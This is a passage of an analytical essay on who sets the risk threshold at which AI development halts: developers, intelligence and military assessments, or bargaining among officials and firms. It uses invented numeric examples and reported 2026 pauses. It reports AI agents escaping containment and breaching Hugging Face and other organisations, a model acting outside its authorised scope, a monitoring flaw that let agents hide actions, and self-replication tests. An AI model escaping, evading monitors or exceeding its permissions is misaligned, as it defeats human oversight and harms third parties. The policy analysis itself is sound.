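| 7 August | OpenAI | Slowed the release of Astra and tightened controls on internal work | Could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Misuse | OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily |
| August, announced on the 18th | OpenAI | Paused RL training of models meant for release for two weeks and held the largest run until the 28th | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber results | Loss of control | None |
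| Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Anthropic | Halted external cyber tests and paused higher-risk RL environments | Improving alignment and security, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations | Loss of control | None |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and restricted its full cyber abilities to a few testers | Astra met the framework's threshold | Misuse | None |
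| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Loss of control | None |
| Reported on 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Loss of control | None |

The division between misuse and loss of control is approximate. A model good enough to hack well-defended targets would be useful to criminals and also better at breaking out of its developer's own systems. OpenAI's framework mentions both dangers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August protocols as an attempt to keep control of models during training, although Astra's value to hackers was part of the reason for them.

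The record strongly supports the claim that companies make these decisions. None of the reports describes a government order. The closest is a White House official's statement, in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

Support for the companies' written thresholds is weaker. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came only after escapes, and no case in the table involved the self-improvement threshold. Astra did lead to a finding under the framework, but the finding didn't delay its release for long. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Outsiders might have expected a longer stop from the promise to "halt further development".

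OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that it used August to build them. This reply is consistent with the framework's text, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

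The Astra case suggests that a company's danger threshold depends on its safeguards as well as on capability. In this invented example, the executives stopped training at capability 40 because they put the risk at 0.25% per point and would accept a total of 10%. If two weeks of work on isolation and monitoring persuaded them that the risk was now 0.2% per point, their threshold would rise to 50. They could then restart training at capability 45 without being any more willing to take risks than before. The safety team might agree that the safeguards had improved but still think the improvement too small.

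The pauses are also weak evidence of how a company would respond if safety required a long halt. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in August. Experts told Fortune the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Delayed products would cost more, but a competitor can't get far ahead in 11 days or two weeks, as it could in a year.

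OpenAI has continued to release other models since October, including GPT-6.1 Terra, a relative of the one it shelved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 31 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Training had already resumed by then, so the request could affect only what OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment for public release.

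### When the developer doesn't know first

The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that developers see the evidence first. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. It replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI had already studied the incident and knew what to look for.

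METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, carried out a pilot review inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Such a flaw matters because a developer can stop a run in 35 seconds only if it knows that something is wrong. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

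Governments may find out even later. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review that began in July. The State Department learned of the first stray visa application about five months after Anthropic's model filed it. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than 15 days, so a company could discover a problem, stop training, repair its systems and start again before a report was due.

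### Disagreement within companies

An AI company can be as divided as a state. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carrying Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

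A disagreement over how to build the models was behind the dismissals. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. The three dismissed researchers had warned colleagues that some new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the leak inquiry began after a September article claimed that Astra's design made its reasoning less visible.

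A design like that might not make loss of control more likely, but it would weaken the evidence people use to estimate the risk. A cautious researcher might then raise the estimate, while an executive who had seen no new sign of danger might leave it unchanged. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment, so the two sides may disagree less about the danger than about what one company should give up to reduce it.

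Other researchers have left by choice. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. If the people with the highest risk estimates are the most likely to leave, the average estimate among those who remain will fall, and the company's threshold may rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

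A board has the formal power to overrule a chief executive who ignores the safety staff, but a board that remembers what happened at OpenAI may hesitate to stop a training run that the chief executive wants to continue. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and agreed within five days to his return, after nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave. The parallel is loose, because the board had not accused him of crossing a safety threshold.

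### Disagreement between companies

The United States has several frontier developers, and their leaders disagree about how cautious to be. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for industry-wide coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

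AI companies could be reckless as a group even if each one wanted to be careful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as scientists who could each publish a dangerous discovery. Each member honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, but each estimate contains some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if all the others correctly think it is a mistake.

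Suppose five companies could each build a system that ought not to be built, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly going ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. To bring that down to 20%, each company would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 20% however many companies there were. The real figure is presumably in between, but competition could push it back up. Once one company has gone ahead, OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's condition about having a lead give the others a reason to follow.

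Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that members of such a group defer to one another, for instance by sharing evidence or taking a vote. In the example, if a company could go ahead only when at least three of the five judged it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 67% to about 6%. Amodei's proposal for coordination would be a step in this direction. But it would require the agreement of companies that see less need for it, and a purely American arrangement would leave out Chinese developers.

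The curse implies that a state's effective threshold is the highest one set by any company able to reach the frontier, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If five American companies would stop at capabilities of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 70, and all of them can reach the frontier, development in the country continues until 70, however early the other four stop.

### Whether companies should choose the acceptable risk

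Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think that companies have made a decision that belongs to the public. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and that public values should determine how much of it to accept. He regarded experts making that decision as a mark of an autocratic society. By this standard, Compton overstepped when he gave Oppenheimer an acceptable probability of igniting the atmosphere.

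Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Elected representatives and regulators could debate a number like that. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no agreed equivalent, so companies with an interest in selling it have set the limits themselves and used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards.

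They think developers may supply the risk estimate in the formula but shouldn't set the tolerance. A company's tolerance might be too high if it counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose a new model would earn its maker $100 billion, while a loss of control would destroy the company, worth $1 trillion, and do $100 trillion of damage in all. The company would then tolerate a risk of 10%, while a government that counted everyone's losses and a total public benefit of $2 trillion would tolerate 2%.

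The paper is mainly about military uses of AI, so extending its objection to cover loss of control goes beyond the paper. Khlaaf and Myers West regard "existential" risks as speculative, and they criticise AI safety organisations as well as the companies. They would object to OpenAI's safety researchers choosing the national risk tolerance as much as to its executives choosing it.

Treasury Secretary Bessent takes nearly the opposite view, that the labs must accept responsibility. The Straits Times reports that he also called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and urged the industry to police itself and find solutions. One reason to agree with him is that the people at the labs understand the models best and can act fastest. But a company can be responsible for making a model safe without being entitled to decide how safe it must be, just as airlines maintain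 their own aircraft to standards that regulators set.

A public limit on risk would not have to slow down a response, because Congress could set it beforehand and leave engineers to apply it in the 15 minutes after a model escaped. The harder problem is that risk estimates are so uncertain. If Anthropic finds its own threshold assessments uncomfortably subjective, a company that wanted to continue could meet a strict public limit by adopting a lower estimate.

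Khlaaf and Myers West address who ought to set the threshold. But if they are right that technologists have already taken over the decision, their criticism also supports the claim that developers set it in practice.

### Whether a state can overrule its companies

The developer-centred view is vulnerable if the government can overrule a company, which existing laws allow only in part. California's law on frontier AI requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with this law and the European Union's code of practice. Members of Congress have proposed a stronger measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office discusses alongside the Astra case.

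Governments can also use their purchases to pressure companies. In the formula, a large contract adds to the benefit of continuing. Threatening to cancel it could make a company more cautious if officials wanted safer models, or less cautious if they wanted more powerful ones. The Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, but the company has since expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, according to a Business Today headline. One department's refusal to buy may therefore give it little influence over when a company stops training.

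The effect of a power to overrule developers depends on which side is more cautious. Suppose the law allowed the political leader in the invented example, whose threshold is 60, to halt any training run. This would make no difference to a company whose executives stop at 40, because they would already have stopped. But the company that stops only at 70 would now have to stop at 60, so the country's effective threshold would fall to 60. To raise the more cautious company's threshold, the leader would need a separate power to make its engineers continue a run they thought too dangerous.

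## The view that intelligence and military assessments set the threshold

Before a government overrules a company or attacks a rival's project, it has to find out how dangerous the system is. A third view therefore holds that the state's threshold is set by the intelligence analysts who estimate what a rival can do and the military planners who prepare the response. This view best fits decisions about foreign projects, because American intelligence agencies mainly study other countries and nobody has asked them to decide when an American company should stop a training run.

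### Why the agencies' judgement might prevail

The CIA has served 14 presidents since 1947, and an analyst of Chinese computing may keep the job through several presidencies. A new president inherits the agencies' files, sources and habits of judgement, and has to rely on people who can find out what is happening inside a Chinese data centre.

In the invented example, the political leader's threshold would rise to 75 if the leader adopted the intelligence agency's estimate of the risk, compared with 30 under the safety team's. The choice of adviser could therefore move the threshold by 45 points even if the leader accepts the same amount of risk.

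Some critics of MAIM doubt that governments would have the foresight to threaten a rival's AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI development, and cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, because such work is already part of their mandate, even when the stakes are low. They add that many American analysts understand AI's strategic importance and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too.

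The point about mandates is convincing because the agencies can begin this work before any leader has thought about losing control of AI. It shows that they would be ready to act, but it doesn't show that they would decide when to act.

Preparing an attack gives planners some influence over that choice, since a leader in a hurry can only pick from the options already prepared. American analysts had studied the Iranian site at Fordow for about 15 years before the 2025 attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, military advisers told Kennedy that an air strike would destroy about 90% of the known Soviet missiles at best. Kennedy, who already leaned towards a naval blockade, himself decided that 90% was not enough and chose the blockade.

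### How a National Intelligence Estimate is made

The most authoritative American intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view of an issue. The White House, Congress or a military commander usually asks for one. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, then has its specialist on the subject draw up the questions and send them to the agencies for comment.

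One or more analysts draft the estimate. Representatives of the agencies go through it together, often line by line, and argue about the evidence and the wording. The agencies that collected the evidence also review how reliable their sources are. An agency that still disagrees can record a dissent in the text or a footnote. The heads of the agencies then meet under the director to approve the estimate, which goes to the president and other senior officials. The process generally takes months, although the agencies can finish in a few weeks if they must.

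Analysts express probability and confidence separately. Under a 2015 directive, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence can be high, moderate or low, depending on how good the evidence is. In 2007, for example, the agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted it.

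With AI, these phrases could hide the differences that matter most. The leader in the example thinks each point of capability adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk, so "very unlikely" would cover every capability level from 20 to 80. Analysts could use the phrase both at capability 55, where the risk is about 14%, and at 65, where it is about 16%, even though the leader would continue at 55 and stop at 65.

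By convention, American analysts also don't recommend policy. They can estimate a rival's capability and the probability of losing control, but they don't say how much risk the country should accept. Even if every agency agreed on the estimates, they would settle the threshold only if the leader had already decided what probability was too high.

### Soviet missiles in 1961

One document can also contain several estimates. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in June 1961 the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had ready. The agencies issued a revised estimate in September, which is available in the State Department's *Strength and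 Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, June 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department | 75–125 | Accepted the main text |
| Army and Navy | No more than a few | Accepted the main text |
| Air Force | At least 120 | About 50 |

The estimates fell because of new evidence, much of it from satellite photographs. By September, analysts had positively identified three missile complexes, all still under construction. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviet Union was most likely to deploy ICBMs.

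The Air Force's intelligence chief lowered his figure too, but less than the others. He argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been suitable for deployment for over 18 months and that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. He expected about 250 launchers by mid-1963, while the main text forecast 75 to 125.

The Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the same number. The figures in June's main text were 12 to 25 times too high, and the Air Force's figure was at least 30 times too high. The Army and Navy's dissent was the most accurate view in June, but the Air Force's dissent was the least accurate in September. A leader therefore can't rely on a rule such as "trust the majority" or "trust the dissenters".

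Suppose a president had decided to act once the Soviet Union had 100 launchers. In June 1961 he would have acted if he believed the Air Force's estimate, waited if he believed the Army and Navy's, and been unsure if he relied on the main text. If agencies disagreed this much about a Chinese AI project, the effective threshold would depend on which of them the president believed.

The agencies' assessments grew closer because satellites could photograph launch pads. Satellites can also find data centres, but a photograph can't show how capable the models inside are or how well developers control them. Disagreements about AI may therefore last longer.

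### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It found no compelling evidence of a comprehensive effort to build a bomb and declined to predict when Iraq might have one.

Part of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The State Department's analysts and the Energy Department's experts thought they were probably for something else, such as artillery rockets. The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but based this on other evidence. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in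 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

The dissent was right about the main point but did not change the decision to go to war. Senators had requested the estimate, not the White House, which was already preparing for a possible war. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. In July 2003, a White House official said President George W. Bush had not read the whole document. It is hard to argue that the estimate set the state's threshold if the president didn't ask for it or read all of it, though its majority view helped him make his case to Congress.

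### What leaders and analysts look at

Leaders and analysts may also disagree because they pay attention to different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo uses archives and interviews to find out what evidence leaders and intelligence organisations relied on when they judged an adversary's intentions. She studies three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the second-term Reagan administration facing the Soviet Union.

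Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially personal meetings with the other side. Intelligence organisations relied more on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the expertise to track and could often count. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and made the disastrous mistake of believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's summits with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him, rightly, to trust the Soviet leader, while American intelligence analysts, who concentrated on Soviet forces, were slower to conclude that Soviet aims had changed.

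Yarhi-Milo doesn't discuss AI, but if her finding carries over, a president might judge a Chinese project by his impression of Xi Jinping, while the agencies judged it by chips, electricity and data centres. Neither method would help much in judging the risk of losing control. A leader can be sincere about restraint and still have engineers who build a system they can't contain, and chip counts are a poor guide to safeguards. A president reassured at a summit about China's intentions might wrongly feel reassured about accidents too.

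### Whether military planners fear falling behind more than accidents

In the example, the military planners have the highest threshold, partly because they accept more risk than the intelligence agency. A plausible reason is that a country expects its planners to prevent defeat. They are likely to get the blame if a rival gains a decisive weapon, but if a company loses control of an AI system, the blame will probably fall on the company. A threat from a rival can also bring a military service more money.

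The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles fit this explanation. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird observe that the service likely to benefit from a larger threat made the worst exaggerations. In 1960, the Air Force predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* agrees that the Air Force gained from high estimates but warns that its motives are hard to establish. Air Force analysts may have believed their figures.

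The history of nuclear-armed bombers gives more direct evidence about accidents. In the 1960s the Air Force kept some of them in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker over Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the flights, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted. The flights continued on a smaller scale until another armed bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968. Military leaders knew about the danger of accidents but thought the protection was worth the risk.

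The Pentagon's leadership has expressed a similar preference about AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, in which he argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Planners can see from the strategy how their superiors want them to weigh the two risks, though they may not agree with Hegseth, who is a political appointee.

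There is also evidence that soldiers are not generally reckless. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts found that American military leaders were no more eager than civilian advisers to start using force, though they tended to favour using more of it once a president had decided to intervene. Commanders also need to control their weapons, so an AI system that its operators can't control is of little use to them.

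In a survey released in September 2026, dozens of serving and retired officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. These are personal opinions, which officials might not be willing or able to put into a formal assessment. Still, if many planners believe the risk is that high, they would not keep racing for long with a tolerance of 14%.

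### Official assessments of losing control of AI

No intelligence agency appears to have published an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, though classified estimates may exist. The nearest American document is the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in March 2026. Verkkouutiset's *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi* (2026), a Finnish news report, says the assessment's one short chapter on AI treats it as a force affecting other threats, such as China and terrorism, and not as an actor in its own right. The assessment does warn that militaries need to manage the dangers of autonomy before they deploy AI.

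In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) concludes that American agencies think AI mainly magnifies existing threats, and he agrees. A British assessment from October 2023, which drew on intelligence agencies' work, likewise forecast that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones up to 2025. But a short public chapter may omit loss of control because the subject is secret, because it is not a foreign threat, or because analysts doubt the risk. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the agencies think the risk is low.

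Senior officials have used stronger language. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's report *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như "vũ khí hạt nhân"*. The comparison shows how powerful he thinks AI is, but not how likely people are to lose control of it.

The same report, however, describes how the government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials can therefore influence a release on security grounds, although the companies' pauses from August onwards involved no reported government order. The June controls limited who could use finished models but did not stop a training run, and no public intelligence estimate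 explains them.

Government testing institutes come closer to measuring the danger. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power. In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests took place under controlled conditions and measured whether models could replicate, not whether they tend to. The 60% is therefore not a probability of losing control, though an analyst might raise their estimate of that probability because of it.

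The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable than leading American models and easier for attackers to hijack. These findings are useful for assessing a rival, but DeepSeek had already released the models, and the center can't test a secret Chinese system in the same way.

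An official estimate would also need to define loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that nobody controls the system and that there is no clear way to regain control. A coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions might meet the first definition but not the second. An analyst asked how likely a loss of control is within five years could reasonably answer "almost certain" under the first definition and "very unlikely" under the second.

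Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They borrow the boundary between the first two from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation). They value extinction at roughly $550 trillion.

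This scale measures how bad a loss of control would be, and Stix and colleagues deliberately don't estimate how likely it is. Officials could not use the scale alone to decide when to stop. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that continuing to develop AI is worth $2 trillion to the public. An event costing $1.4 billion would not justify stopping even if it were certain. For an event costing $550 trillion, the tolerable risk would be about 0.4%. The $1.4 billion boundary could help officials decide when an incident deserves a national response, but a danger threshold also needs a probability and a view of the benefits.

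A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department assess how likely such events are. That would give the United States an official probability from outside the intelligence agencies.

### How much the agencies can find out

Assessments depend on access to AI models, and in the United States the companies control much of that access. The testing institutes have relied largely on voluntary agreements to examine models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies build enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on private companies' assurances. Until they can, the government may adopt a developer's risk estimate with little change, and developers would then have much of the influence over a threshold set by intelligence assessments.

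Agencies don't need permission to spy on Chinese companies, but they may still learn too little. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it hasn't released, so outsiders have a limited view of what they can do. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead states to act too early or by mistake, though they consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence rather than of MAIM in particular. An error as large as the one in June 1961 could lead a government to sabotage a project that was far below its threshold.

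The agencies could also be too slow. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it might take days to weeks. The agencies could write a full estimate in months to years, but probably not in days to weeks. In a fast recursion, they could influence the outcome mainly through warnings and plans prepared earlier.

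### Advice that a leader can ignore or shape

Even a timely and accurate estimate doesn't bind a president, as Trump showed in 2025 when he dismissed his intelligence director's testimony on Iran. He may be equally hard to persuade about AI. Sanger and Volz write in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that when a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was what would happen if America didn't win.

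Leaders can also pressure the people who write the estimates. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted Trump's grounds for deporting some Venezuelans under a wartime law. The next month, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing an unwelcome conclusion. Either way, an analyst who saw this might hesitate to write that an American AI project was too dangerous to continue.

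The commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq reported in 2005 that it had found no case where political pressure made analysts change their judgements, though it thought the expectation of war had discouraged them from questioning their assumptions. AI analysts could be discouraged in a similar way, because Clayton, who as Director of National Intelligence would approve any estimate of the danger, also leads the task force charged with keeping America ahead in AI.

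Agencies can oppose a leader by declining to prepare an option, as Israel's military and intelligence chiefs did in 2010 when they resisted an order to prepare for an attack on Iran. Agencies that do this have more power than an adviser, because the leader needs their cooperation as well as their information.

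## The view that the threshold results from bargaining between officials, agencies and firms

A fourth view treats the state's danger threshold as the result of bargaining between officials, agencies and AI companies, who each have their own threshold and some power to help or obstruct a decision. If a leader needs their cooperation, the state's threshold may depend on what they will agree to. The theories behind this view come from research on foreign policy, legislatures and committees and don't discuss losing control of AI, so applying them here is an inference.

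### How a state can do something nobody chose

The political scientist Graham Allison developed the best-known version in a 1969 article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, both about the Cuban missile crisis. Allison thought most analysts explained a government's actions as if it were one chess player moving pieces towards a goal. He suggested that several people might be moving the pieces, either by following separate routines or by arguing over each move.

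In Graham Allison's organisational-process model, a government's actions are mostly the output of large organisations following established routines. Leaders can choose between these routines but can't quickly invent new ones. On 4 October 1962, for example, the committee in charge of American spy flights decided to send a U-2 aircraft over western Cuba, where analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The flight that found them took place on 14 October, after the CIA and the Air Force had spent about half of those ten days arguing over whose pilots should fly.

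Routine also affected the Air Force's estimate that an air strike would destroy at most 90% of the missiles. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so planners assumed that some might move before the bombers arrived. Allison reports that civilian experts looked again the following week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, and found that moving the missiles would take six days.

Routines could limit a president's choices about AI in the same way. If officials have prepared only to block a dangerous model's release, a president who wants to stop its training may have to wait while someone works out how.

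In Allison's governmental-politics model, the people at the top of these organisations have different jobs, notice different sides of a problem and bargain over what to do. Allison calls the outcome a "resultant", a physics term for the combined effect of forces pulling in different directions. The outcome may differ from what any participant wanted.

At capability 55, three of the five actors in the invented example want to stop and two want to carry on. They might agree to stop the largest training run and let smaller ones continue. The safety team would think this too risky and the planners would think it too slow, but each might accept it for fear of getting something worse. The state would then have partly stopped at 55, even though none of the actors set their threshold at that level.

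Allison's conclusion about nuclear deterrence applies directly to MAIM. He thought the chance of an attack depended mainly on whether one could emerge from the attacking government's internal politics. It therefore matters who in that government can order an attack, and whether any of them could solve a problem of their own by doing so. His example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan went ahead even though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, expected victories for six months to a year but had no confidence in winning a longer war. A government could similarly sabotage a rival's AI project, or press on with its own, when some of its best-informed members expected this to end badly.

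In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains how a state can get stuck with a policy nobody likes. He counts the actors who must agree before a policy can change. Adding an actor can never make change easier, and change generally becomes harder as the actors' preferences move further apart. Suppose that limits on AI training run from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). The existing limits are at 4, a company wants 2, a government agency wants 8, and either can block a change. The company will block anything stricter than 4 and the agency will block anything looser, so the limits stay at 4 even though neither wants that level.

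Now suppose that one of the company's models escapes and it decides that 6 would be best. Both sides would accept stricter limits, but the result depends on who makes the proposal. The company would propose 6. The agency could propose 7.9, and the company would accept if the only alternative were 4, because 7.9 is slightly closer to 6. Tsebelis calls the actor who makes the proposal the agenda setter.

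### How the decision rule changes the threshold

The five actors in the invented example have thresholds of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Even if none of them changes their mind, a country could halt at any of these levels, depending on who has to agree.

| Rule for halting | Capability at which the state halts |
|---|---|
| Any one actor can halt development | 20 |
| The company's executives decide alone | 40 |
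| A majority must want a halt | 50 |
| The political leader decides alone | 60 |
| All five must agree to a halt | 70 |

More generally, if some number of the five must want a halt, the state halts once the danger has passed that many of their thresholds. If the rule required four, the state would halt at 60, just as it would if the leader decided alone. An outsider could not tell from the halt alone which rule the country was using.

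The rule also determines whose opinion is worth changing. If the planners' threshold rose from 70 to 90, a country that decided by majority would still halt at 50, but one that needed unanimity would wait until 90. Under majority rule, a company that wanted more time would do better to lobby the intelligence agency, whose threshold is in the middle. If it raised the agency's threshold from 50 to 65, the country would halt at 60.

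Better evidence can make the choice of rule less important. When new tests gave all five actors the same risk estimate, their thresholds moved to between 40 and 60. Any of the rules in the table would then set the halt at either 40 or 60, so the gap between the most and least cautious rules would shrink from 50 points to 20.

A requirement for unanimity can make a country very cautious or very bold, depending on what happens when people disagree. If training continues until everyone agrees to stop it, the country halts at 70. If every large training run needs a licence that all five must approve, the safety team can refuse one at 20. American companies don't need such a licence, so training generally continues when people within the US government disagree.

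### Why a halt and a strike can follow different rules

A company's executives can halt their own training run without asking anyone, as the pauses of 2026 showed. In the earlier example, they did so at 40 and the leader attacked a rival's project at 60. But a president who orders an attack needs intelligence officers to find the right building and military planners to prepare the operation. If both groups also had to agree, the strike would come only at 70, when the planners did. If the planners would obey an order they disagreed with, it would still come at 60.

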